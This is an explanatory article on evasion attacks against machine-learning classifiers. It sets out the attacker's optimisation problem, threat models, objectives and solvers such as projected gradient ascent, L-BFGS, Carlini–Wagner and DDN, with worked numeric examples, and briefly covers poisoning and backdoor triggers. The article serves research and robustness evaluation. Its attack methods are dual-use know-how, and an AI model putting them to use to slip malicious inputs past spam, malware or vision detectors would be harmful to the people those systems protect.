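# Evasion attacks on classifiers as one optimisation problem

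## Classifiers, evasion attacks and the attacker's assumptions

An evasion attack changes an input to an already trained classifier so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, a spammer might add harmless words to an advertisement until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might shift the pixels of a photograph, by amounts too small to see, until an image-recognition network mislabels it. An input that has been successfully altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have published dozens of ways to compute adversarial examples, and most of them solve the same optimisation problem, in which the attacker maximises some objective over the changes available to them.

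### From features to a label

A classifier is a function that takes a description of an object and returns one class from a fixed list. The description is a vector of numbers, x, whose entries are called features. For a greyscale image, the features can be the brightness values of the pixels. For an email, there can be one feature per word in a vocabulary, equal to 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes a PDF file by how often each of roughly 100 keywords occurs in its internal structure.

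Most two-class classifiers use a discriminant function g to turn the features x into a real number, the score, and then a threshold to turn the score into a label. Under the usual convention in security work, a negative score means legitimate and any other score means malicious, so the points where g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. A classifier with more than two classes computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these scores are called logits before they are converted to probabilities.

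The simplest discriminant function is linear: g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Each weight wᵢ is the change in the score when feature i increases by one. Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, is linear. For each word in a message, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that word is in spam than in legitimate mail. A support vector machine (SVM) with a nonlinear kernel replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities between x and the training examples, so the boundary can be curved. A neural network produces curved boundaries by composing many simple functions in layers.

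To train the classifier, the developer collects examples with known labels and picks a loss function, which is small when the score agrees with the true label and large when it does not. A common choice is log(1 + exp(−y·g(x))), where the true label y is +1 or −1. For a malicious example (y = +1), the loss is about 0.05 if the score is 3 and about 3.05 if the score is −3. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over the training data, usually with an added term that discourages extreme weights.

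To decide how to adjust the weights, the algorithm computes a gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and differentiates the attack objective with respect to x. The result is the input gradient, which points in the direction in feature space in which the objective rises fastest. An attacker trying to pass off a malicious input wants to lower g, and can use either −g or the loss as the objective. When y = +1, the chain rule gives the input gradient of the loss given here as −∇g(x)/(1 + exp(g(x))), which has the same direction as −∇g(x) but a different length.

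How informative this direction is depends on the classifier. Biggio and colleagues worked out the gradient ∇g(x) for the main types. For a linear classifier, it is the weight vector w at every point, so an attacker who knows w knows the best direction everywhere. An SVM with the popular RBF kernel measures the similarity between x and each training example xᵢ as exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which decreases with distance. Its gradient is a weighted sum of terms pointing towards or away from the training examples, and it varies with x. For a neural network, the gradient is computed layer by layer using the chain rule.

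### Measuring a change

The perturbation δ is the changed input minus the original. Four measures of its size are common in the literature, and each gives a different value for δ = (3, 0, −4).

- ℓ0 counts the features that changed: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 4.

(Strictly, ℓ0 is no norm, because doubling δ leaves it where it was, but the name has stuck.)

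The choice of measure affects which changes an attacker may make. In an image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under all four measures. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 under ℓ∞, but 2.8 under ℓ2, 78.4 under ℓ1 and 784 under ℓ0. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the shift but not the single-pixel change, while an ℓ0 limit of 1 does the opposite. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the ℓ∞ limit as a cap on the change to each pixel, with no cap on how many pixels change.

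In spam filtering, a measure of this kind is easy to interpret, since the ℓ1 distance between two lists of ones and zeros is the number of words added or removed. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also let each feature have its own weight, so that deleting the web address a spam message exists to advertise counts for more than deleting a filler word. For images, the distances are a rougher stand-in for what a person would notice, which *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) acknowledges is hard to model. The same paper also objects to measuring distance between real-valued images, because stored images hold integers.

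### Goal, knowledge and capability

A limit on δ is one assumption about the attacker. The full set of assumptions is called the threat model, and it conventionally covers what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

In an evasion attack, the attacker usually wants an integrity violation, in which the malicious input gets through while the system keeps working normally for everyone else. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes this from attacks on availability, which make the system useless to its legitimate users, and attacks on privacy, which extract information about the model or its users. When there are more than two classes, the goal must also specify whether the attacker will accept any wrong label or only a particular one.

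Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four mounts a white-box attack. An attack with any less knowledge is black-box in the broad sense of the term, though usage varies. Biggio and Roli use "gray-box" when the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the parameters. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for the real one.

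Attackers are completely ignorant of a classifier less often than the label "black-box" implies. If a malware detector watches what a program does when it runs, for example, inserting code that never executes will not change its verdict. Even an attacker who can only submit files and read off labels therefore has to find out what sort of features the detector uses. Evaluators mostly assume white-box access, in which the attacker knows everything about the model. This permits the strongest attacks, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 position paper on evaluation, gives that as the reason white-box access became the most common setting in robustness research.

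Capability covers what the attacker can alter, and it distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In an evasion attack, the classifier g is fixed and the attacker changes the input x. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes g by altering the training data or the trained model itself. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by rewording a message, or poison it by getting mislabelled messages into its next training set. Backdoor attacks can look like a mixture, because the attacker plants a weakness during training and later sets it off with a trigger in the input, such as a mark on a stop sign that makes a backdoored network read a speed limit. Biggio and Roli count them as poisoning, which seems right, since the trigger would do nothing to a network that nobody had tampered with.

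The application also limits the attacker's capability. For example, changes that help malware evade a detector are useless if they stop it from running.

The taxonomy maintained by the US standards institute NIST (2025) still sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD's summary lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems, and adds prompt injection and several others for generative ones. But research papers often treat knowledge and capability as either present or absent, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes.

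*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. It is trivial to refute if the attacker may do anything, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog then "defeats" every classifier. It is impossible to refute if nobody has said what the attacker may do, because the defender can dismiss each successful attack as one the defence was never meant to stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates obtained under different threat models measure different risks and cannot be compared.

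### One attack for each classifier

The earliest attacks in this line came from spam-filtering research, and each relied on the mathematical form of the classifier it targeted. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) used an integer program to find the word changes that would get a message past a naive Bayes filter with the least effort. This works because the filter's score is a sum over words. Of the 481 spam messages in one corpus, the filter missed 94 before the attack (at the mildest of three penalties for blocking real mail) and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words.

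Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) instead assumed that the attacker could only submit inputs and see their labels, and they assigned a penalty to each change the attacker made. For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can evade the classifier with a penalty within any chosen factor of the minimum, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. This is possible because a near-optimal attacker need only change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty.

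Nelson and colleagues then extended the result to convex-inducing classifiers. These divide the space of inputs into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, and so is an anomaly detector that accepts any input inside a sphere.

In a kernel SVM or a neural network, the score need not be a sum over features, the best feature to change can differ from point to point, and neither side of the decision boundary has to be convex. Dalvi and colleagues had left SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers to future work, and for some years researchers could hope that nonlinear classifiers were safer than linear ones.

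Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware detector on an SVM with an RBF kernel and tested it against the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. The attack succeeded for 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation made it robust. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was of a kind suited to linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one was little evidence of security. Šrndić and Laskov later confirmed this when they used a gradient-based attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. The first attack had failed because it did not suit the classifier. As long as each type of classifier had its own attack, nobody could tell such a mismatch from real security, which is the practical reason for a formulation that applies to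 all of them.

Two papers from 2013 used the gradient to find evasion attacks. Biggio and colleagues wanted to test detectors of spam and malware. Their method requires only that g be differentiable, and they ran the same procedure against linear SVMs, kernel SVMs and neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label and expected to see changes to the objects or the background, but the changes they found were nearly invisible. They posted the paper on 21 December 2013, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014, which is why many later papers date the whole subject from 2014.

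Biggio and Roli call that date a misconception and trace the field back to the spam papers of 2004. They have a stake in this because they helped make one of the two discoveries, but the record of attacks on linear filters supports their view. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds a technical reason to read the two lines of work together, which is that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. People had often thought this flaw was specific to deep networks.

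### A running example

Linear classifiers already have this weakness, so we can follow most of these attacks by hand with just two features. Let the discriminant function be g(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 2, where a positive score means malicious, and let the attacker start from x = (2, 1). The score is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, so the classifier flags the input as malicious.

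## One problem: an objective maximised over a set of allowed changes

To get this input past the classifier, the attacker has to make its score negative. How far they can lower it depends on how much the two features may change, whether some changes are off limits, and whether the attacker knows the weights 4 and −3. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, combine these assumptions in one problem:

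x* ∈ argmax A(x′, y, κ), over all x′ in Φ(x)

Here x is the original input and y its true label. The feasible set Φ(x) contains every input into which the attacker may turn x. The attacker's objective A assigns each of these candidates a number for how well it serves the attacker, and x* is a candidate with the highest number. (The symbol ∈ allows for ties.)

The remaining symbol, κ, stands for what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can compute A exactly. The black-box attacker in this paper knows only the features, so it must compute A on a surrogate trained on similar data, and the result may not work on the target.

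For evasion attacks, Demontis and colleagues build Φ(x) from a limit on the size of the perturbation, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and a lower and an upper bound on each feature. The bounds keep pixels within their valid range, and can also freeze a feature if both are set to its current value. Setting only the lower bound to the current value lets the feature increase but not decrease, which suits file formats where adding content is easy but removing it breaks the file.

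In the running example, let A = −g, and let a white-box attacker have an ℓ2 budget of 1. The gradient of A is (−4, 3) at every point and has length 5, so the best move is one unit in that direction, to (1.2, 1.6). The score drops by 5, from 3 to −2, and the input is classified as legitimate. Now suppose that only the bounds in Φ(x) change, so that features can increase but not decrease. Increasing x₁ would raise the score, so the attacker's best move is to leave x₁ unchanged and raise x₂ to 2. The score is then 0, which still counts as malicious.

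### Climbing the objective

With two features and a linear score, we can read the answer off the gradient. For other classifiers, Demontis and colleagues use projected gradient ascent:

1. Start at x′ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient of A at the current point and move along it by a step size η.
3. If the new point lies outside Φ(x), project it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a step changes A by no more than a small tolerance t.

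In the example, a step of η = 0.5 leads from (2, 1) to (0, 2.5), a distance of 2.5. Projection shortens the move to length 1 and gives (1.2, 1.6). Another step in the same direction, followed by projection, ends at the same point, so A no longer changes and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm chooses η at each step with a line search, which tries up to 20 step sizes by bisection and looks for the one with the highest A after projection. Each trial needs a new value of A but no new gradient. The stated reason for the line search in SecML, a software library that implements these attacks, is to save gradient computations. Demontis and colleagues cap the algorithm at 1,000 steps, though it usually settles after about a hundred.

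The stopping rule depends on A, not on the label, so the algorithm continues past the decision boundary for as long as A keeps rising. It can also stop too early, at a point where A is higher than at neighbouring points but lower than elsewhere in Φ(x). This cannot happen with a linear score and a convex feasible set, where every local maximum is a global one. For nonlinear classifiers, Demontis and colleagues therefore add a second run. They pick a random example of the opposite class, project it onto Φ(x) and start the ascent from there. If the attacker wants a classifier to classify a handwritten 8 as a 9, the second run starts from the allowed image closest to some real 9. This run can reach a better maximum than the one near the original image.

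### The 2013 formulation

The evasion part of this framework comes from Biggio and colleagues, who in 2013 stated the problem as minimising g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where x⁰ is the original malicious input, d is a distance suited to the application, and d_max is the budget. This is the same as maximising A over Φ(x) when A = −g and Φ(x) is the set of inputs within d_max of the original. An attacker who doesn't know g uses the surrogate's score, ĝ, instead.

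Strictly speaking, an attacker needs only a score slightly below zero. Biggio and colleagues reject that goal because the defender can undo such an attack by moving the threshold a little. In the running example, a defender who flags everything above −0.5 catches an input with a score of −0.1 but misses the one at −2. A confident error also leaves room for mistakes in the attacker's own knowledge, since an input that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's. (Other attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds, and the two aims lead to different measurements.)

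A low score is less reliable in a part of feature space with no training data, because training leaves g almost unconstrained there. Gradient descent on g can enter such a region and get stuck where g is flat but still positive. If the attacker is using a surrogate, ĝ may also be negative there when the real g is not.

Biggio and colleagues' remedy is to add a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate examples. With the sign changed so that the attacker maximises, their objective is

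A(x′) = −ĝ(x′) + (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ available to the attacker. The kernel k equals 1 when x′ coincides with xᵢ and decays exponentially with the distance between them, at a rate set by h. Up to scale, the sum estimates how densely legitimate examples are packed around x′. The weight λ sets how much this density counts relative to the score. The gradient of the density term is proportional to 1/(nh), so the term has no visible effect unless λ is large enough to make λ/(nh) comparable with the range of ĝ. Biggio and colleagues call the density term the mimicry component, after attacks on network intrusion detectors that disguise malicious traffic as normal.

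They illustrate the term with handwritten digits. A linear SVM trained on 100 images separates 3s from 7s, and the attacker wants it to classify a 3 as a 7. The total change in grey level, on the usual scale of 0 to 255 per pixel, may not exceed 5,000, and each of the 500 steps uses 10 of that total. With λ = 0, the score falls fast and the SVM soon misclassifies the image, which looks only slightly like a 7 to a person. With λ = 10, the score falls more slowly, and the final image looks like a blend of a 3 and a 7.

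Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the mimicry term used up allowed changes unnecessarily against this classifier, because plain descent on g already succeeded. They expect the term to help when the attacker has only a surrogate or when g has flat regions. In their PDF experiment, it helped against nonlinear classifiers but made attacks on linear ones less effective. The solver is the same with or without the term, because the term changes only A.

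### Which objective to maximise

Demontis and colleagues use A = −y·g(x′), which is −g(x′) for a malicious input. With two classes, maximising the training loss instead gives the same points of Φ(x), because the loss rises whenever −y·g rises.

With three or more classes, the choice of objective does affect the answer. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The alternative is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. This difference is positive exactly when the network mislabels the input, and with two classes it reduces to −y·g.

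Cross-entropy has no such threshold. Suppose that a network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The predicted label is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another allowed input, the true class has a probability of 0.45 and one of the wrong classes has 0.55. The predicted label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore prefer the first input, where the attack fails. The gradient of cross-entropy also pushes towards all the wrong classes, each weighted by its current probability, while the gradient of the logit difference pushes only towards the closest competitor.

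The objectives also respond differently to the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten changes no labels but makes the network appear far more certain. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) lists a third objective, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the logit difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so the scale cancels out. The table gives all three objectives for a three-class network in which the first class is the true one.

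| Objective | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (50, 30, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |
| Difference of logits | −2 | −20 |
| Difference of logits ratio | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second column, cross-entropy is almost flat, and a solver whose steps are proportional to the gradient would hardly move.

How much this matters in practice depends on the model. Sheatsley and colleagues ran two attacks on a digit classifier that differed only in the objective, and measured the ℓ∞ budget each needed to push accuracy below 1%. The budget was 0.29 with cross-entropy and 0.24 with the ratio. The gap is noticeable for a one-line change to the attack, though it comes from one small dataset.

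### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

An attacker who will accept any wrong label can maximise the logit difference. Biggio and Roli call this an error-generic attack and write its objective as Ω(x′) = max f_l(x′) − f_k(x′), where k is the true class and the maximum is over all the other classes l. In an error-specific attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The objective becomes −Ω(x′), and k is now the class the attacker wants, so the attack raises that class's logit above all the others. In their example, an error-specific attack made a humanoid robot's vision system, which distinguishes 28 kinds of object, classify a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup.

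An error-specific attack is never easier than an error-generic one under the same Φ(x), because any input classified as the chosen wrong class is also misclassified. If the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct, an error-generic attacker has to close a gap of 2, while an attacker targeting the third class has to close a gap of 4.

Many papers call error-specific attacks "targeted". Biggio and Roli avoid the word because security researchers had already used it for attacks aimed at particular inputs or users rather than at any input or user. An attack that is targeted in that older sense can still succeed by producing any wrong label.

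Poisoning fits the same form, but as a two-level problem. The attacker chooses a training example x′, and A is the loss of the resulting classifier on clean validation data. This loss depends on x′ only through the trained weights w*, which minimise the training objective on the data with x′ included. To follow the gradient of A, the attacker must know how w* would change if x′ changed slightly. Demontis and colleagues obtain this by differentiating the condition that the training gradient is zero at w*, a calculation that involves the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. They used it to derive a new poisoning attack for logistic regression, but Biggio and Roli consider the approach impractical for deep networks because it is computationally demanding and numerically unstable.

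### Is the common form empty?

A sceptic can object that this framing unifies very little, because any search can be written as an argmax. A spammer who inserts random words until a message gets through has "maximised" A if A is defined as 1 for that message and 0 for every other. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, observed that earlier work had almost universally modelled evasion attacks as optimisation problems. The sceptic would take this as evidence only of a shared notation.

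The objection is right about the bare formula, but in the spammer's case nobody could have written down A before the search ended. The formula becomes informative once the evaluator has to specify A, Φ and κ in advance, without reference to the solver. These then correspond to the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and the evaluator can vary one while holding the others fixed. For example, replacing the true weights in κ with a surrogate's, under the same budget and the same solver, measures how much the missing knowledge weakens the attack. Šrndić and Laskov's early test of their PDF detector did not allow this kind of comparison.

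Once the problem is separate from the solver, the same code can run many attacks. In SecML, the target classifier, surrogate, distance, budget, feature bounds and desired class are separate settings of one attack. Leaving the desired class blank makes the attack error-generic, and naming a class makes it error-specific. This reuse is limited because constraints more complicated than simple bounds on each feature tend to need their own solver. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025), which uses attack solvers as components for solving other optimisation problems, reports that no available solver supports constraints on the input and has to work around this. That claim is too broad if it includes simple bounds, which SecML handles.

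Researchers have obtained new attacks by changing one part of the problem and keeping the rest, which is the best answer to the sceptic. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) started from an existing attack on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The original attack could make pedestrians vanish from the network's output. Changing the goal produced an attack that enlarges the pedestrians instead, which would make a self-driving car misjudge their distance. Changing how the size of a perturbation is measured produced one that shifts pixels slightly sideways without altering their colours. The paper presents sample images but no success rates, so it shows that the method generates attacks but gives little evidence of how strong they are.

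Sheatsley and colleagues took eight known attacks apart and sorted the pieces into four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers, and two on-off options (a random starting point, and a change of variables that keeps pixels in range). Each combination is an attack, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. On the digit classifier, they again measured the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%. Under ℓ0, the best new attack needed 41% less than the one known attack. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the best new attacks needed 50% and 8% less than the best known ones.

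These percentages deserve some caution, because two well-known ℓ2 attacks counted as total failures for never getting accuracy below 1%, although they had brought it most of the way down with very little budget. Sheatsley and colleagues call the measure crude. The parts are interchangeable in that any combination runs, but many combinations performed poorly. Only about a third of the ℓ0 attacks succeeded at all. A random starting point was especially harmful to them, because it changes nearly every pixel and uses up most of an ℓ0 budget before the attack begins.

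Researchers still design attacks this way. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes existing methods as maximising the classifier's loss within a norm ball. *MOS-Attack* (2025) changes the objective to score a whole set of adversarial examples together, and adapts an existing gradient solver to maximise it. *Frame the adversary* (2026) changes the feasible set by limiting the size of the perturbation's coefficients in a frame (a collection of building-block signals that may overlap) instead of the size of its pixel values. The solver is again a variant of projected gradient ascent, with the steepest direction recomputed for the new measure of size.

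Li and colleagues had earlier changed both the objective and the solver. Their attacker has no fixed budget and minimises the score plus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The solver picks one feature at random, improves it as far as it can, and moves on to another. It restarts from several random points to avoid poor local optima. It also works on discrete features, such as the presence or absence of a word, because it can try every value. If the classifier still classifies the final input as malicious, the attacker keeps the original, since the change adds a penalty without achieving evasion.

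The common form does not determine which combination to choose. None of Sheatsley and colleagues' 576 attacks gave the lowest accuracy at every budget, and the ranking changed with the dataset, the norm and whether the developer had trained the model on adversarial examples. An evaluator therefore has to try several objectives and solvers against each model and take the lowest resulting accuracy.

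## Largest error within a budget, or smallest change that succeeds

In the running example, an attacker with a budget of 1 spends all of it and brings the score down to −2, although a smaller change would already have got the input through. Many attacks look for that smaller change instead. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark for attack software, cover both aims with a problem that has two objectives:

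minimise ( L(x + δ, y), ‖δ‖ ), with every feature of x + δ inside its bounds

The loss L is high while the classifier gets the input right and low once it gets it wrong. It is the attacker's objective with the sign reversed, L = −A, which in the running example is simply g. The attacker wants both numbers to be small and usually can't have both. Since the gradient of g has length 5, a change of ℓ2 length s lowers the score by at most 5s, so the lowest score within reach is 3 − 5s. Each further drop in the score costs a larger change, and the two-objective form leaves open where to stop. There are three common ways to settle this:

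- A fixed-budget attack minimises L among the changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- A minimum-norm attack minimises ‖δ‖ among the changes that make the classifier err.
- A penalty attack minimises a weighted sum such as ‖δ‖² + c·L, where the weight c > 0 sets how much extra size a drop in the loss is worth.

With a budget of 0.5, the fixed-budget attacker in the example gets the score down to 0.5 and fails. The minimum-norm attacker solves 3 − 5s = 0 and finds s = 3/5 = 0.6, which leads to the input (1.52, 1.36). (To get below 0, the attacker has to go a hair further.)

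For any linear two-class classifier, this smallest change is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding formula for several classes. For each wrong class, the attacker divides the gap between its score and the correct class's score by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, and picks the class with the smallest result. That class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a gap of 2 requires a change of 2 if the difference between the weight vectors has length 1, while a gap of 4 requires a change of only 0.8 if the difference has length 5.

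For the penalty attack, let the loss be max(0, g), so that the attacker gains nothing by going past the boundary. Up to the boundary, the total is s² + c(3 − 5s), which falls until s = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at a change of 0.25 and fails, because the score is still 1.75. It fails for every c below 0.24. At c = 0.24, it reaches the boundary, and a larger c makes no difference, because past the boundary the total is just s², which rises with s.

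For a neural network, the fixed-budget problem is easier to solve than the minimum-norm problem because projection keeps the perturbation within the budget (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*). The minimum-norm problem also fits the common form, with A = −‖δ‖ and a feasible set Φ(x) that contains only inputs the classifier gets wrong. But projecting x onto that set means finding the nearest misclassified input, which is the original problem. The predicted label can't guide the search either, because it jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Penalty attacks avoid this difficulty by turning the misclassification constraint into a second term of the objective.

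### When the versions disagree

Minimising a penalised sum does not always select the same change as a budget does. Suppose an attacker has three candidate changes, with sizes 0, 1 and 2 and remaining losses 3, 2 and 0. With a budget of 1, the attacker picks the middle one, which has the lowest loss within the budget. Under the sum size + c·loss, the three totals are 3c, 1 + 2c and 2. The middle candidate beats the unchanged input only if c is above 1, and beats the largest change only if c is below 0.5, so no value of c gives it the lowest total. On a plot of loss against size, the middle point lies above the straight line between the other two, and such a point never minimises a weighted sum.

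If the size is squared, the totals become 3c, 1 + 2c and 4, and the middle candidate now has the lowest total for any c between 1 and 1.5. If its loss were 2.9, once again no c would give it the lowest total. Squaring doesn't change the fixed-budget answer, because ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 and ‖δ‖² ≤ 1 allow the same changes.

So far the penalty has missed only a failed attack, which does not matter. Subtracting 2.5 from each loss gives 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, which makes the middle candidate the smallest change that succeeds. The sum size + c·loss still never selects it, because subtracting the same number from every loss does not change which total is lowest. But if the attacker clips the new losses at zero, they become 0.5, 0 and 0, and any c above 2 selects the middle candidate. A penalty attack can therefore miss the smallest successful change because of the loss it uses, even with a perfect solver.

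### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues set out to find the smallest ℓ2 change δ that makes a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They replaced this with a penalty problem, minimising c‖δ‖ plus the network's loss for that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant c multiplies the size of the change, not the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which keeps falling after the image crosses the decision boundary.

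For each c, Szegedy and colleagues ran a version of L-BFGS that handles bounds on the variables. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They varied c with an outer line search. They write that they looked for the smallest c that produced the desired label, but this seems to be a slip. A larger c penalises the size of the perturbation more, so the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that still produces that label.

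They also note that the method is exact when the loss is convex in the input and only approximate for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The approximation was still good enough to defeat a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers. An average (root-mean-square) change of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of them.

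### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner kept the penalty and reworked the loss, the bounds and the choice of c in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. To make a network assign class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −m )

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner difference is the amount by which the desired class trails the best of the others. The outer maximum stops rewarding the attacker once the desired class leads by a margin m. With m = 0, this is the clipped loss of the running example. (The original symbol for m is κ, which already stands for the attacker's knowledge.)

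Carlini and Wagner chose this loss by experiment. They compared seven candidates on handwritten digits, with desired classes picked at random. The logit loss and cross-entropy always succeeded, but the logit loss needed a smaller mean ℓ2 change, 3.47 against 4.35. Three losses computed from probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

Their explanation is that a single c works only if the two terms stay in proportion throughout the search. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the logit of the desired class rises almost linearly, much as the score falls in the running example, but the class's probability hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. For a loss based on that probability, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. A c of around a million is large enough to start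 the search, but near the boundary it makes the size term negligible.

To keep pixels within range, the solver optimises a new variable w for each pixel, with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid brightness. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. The attack can then use any optimiser, including Adam, whose momentum from earlier steps would be disturbed by clipping. In practice, the substitution made little difference compared with clipping after every step. With the logit loss, the mean change was 3.47 with the substitution and 3.41 with clipping after every step. Clipping inside the loss did worse, at 4.11, because the gradient vanishes for any pixel outside the valid range.

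On the digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes became larger. A large c did no harm in the running example, and the difference is due to the solver. With m = 0, a large c does no harm if the solver is exact. Once the solution with the lowest total has zero loss, it is also the smallest successful change, because any smaller one would have a lower total. Gradient descent is not exact, and under a large c it moves mainly in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, which can make the change larger than necessary.

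Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison, they tried 20 values by bisection and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library's version of the attack, which updates c after each run according to the loss and keeps the closest successful example from all the runs.

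A perturbation that only just crosses the boundary can fail when someone saves the image, because rounding the pixels to whole numbers can cancel part of it. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time. With rounding included and the easiest wrong class counted for each image, their attack succeeded on every image, with a mean change of 1.36 on digits and 0.17 on small colour photographs. DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear at each step, needed 2.11 and 0.85.

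The penalty form is still in use. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) explains why a "tropical" layer, which works with maxima and sums, resists the standard version, and then adapts the penalty form to networks with such a layer.

### Adjusting the budget during the search

The search for c is expensive, and each image needs its own. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on digits, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and it was often higher for networks trained on adversarial examples. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no c at all. It starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1 and repeats three steps:

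1. Compute the input gradient of cross-entropy at the current input, scale it to a set length and add it to δ.
2. If the current input already fools the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to their range.

The attack returns the smallest successful change it found. The gradient determines only the direction of δ, and the length of δ depends only on the network's label, so it no longer matters that cross-entropy can grow by orders of magnitude during the search.

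In the running example, the direction never changes, so we need only follow ε. With γ = 0.1, ε rises from 1 to 1.1, then falls through 0.99, 0.89, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.65 to 0.58, where the attack fails for the first time. After that, ε alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies it by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 0.99, so the successful sizes fall slowly from 0.65 to 0.605, close to the true minimum of 0.6. A smaller γ would get closer but take longer.

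Rony and colleagues report that DDN needs about a hundredth as many iterations as Carlini–Wagner. In error-generic attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN achieved better results in less than 10 minutes than Carlini–Wagner did in more than 35 hours.

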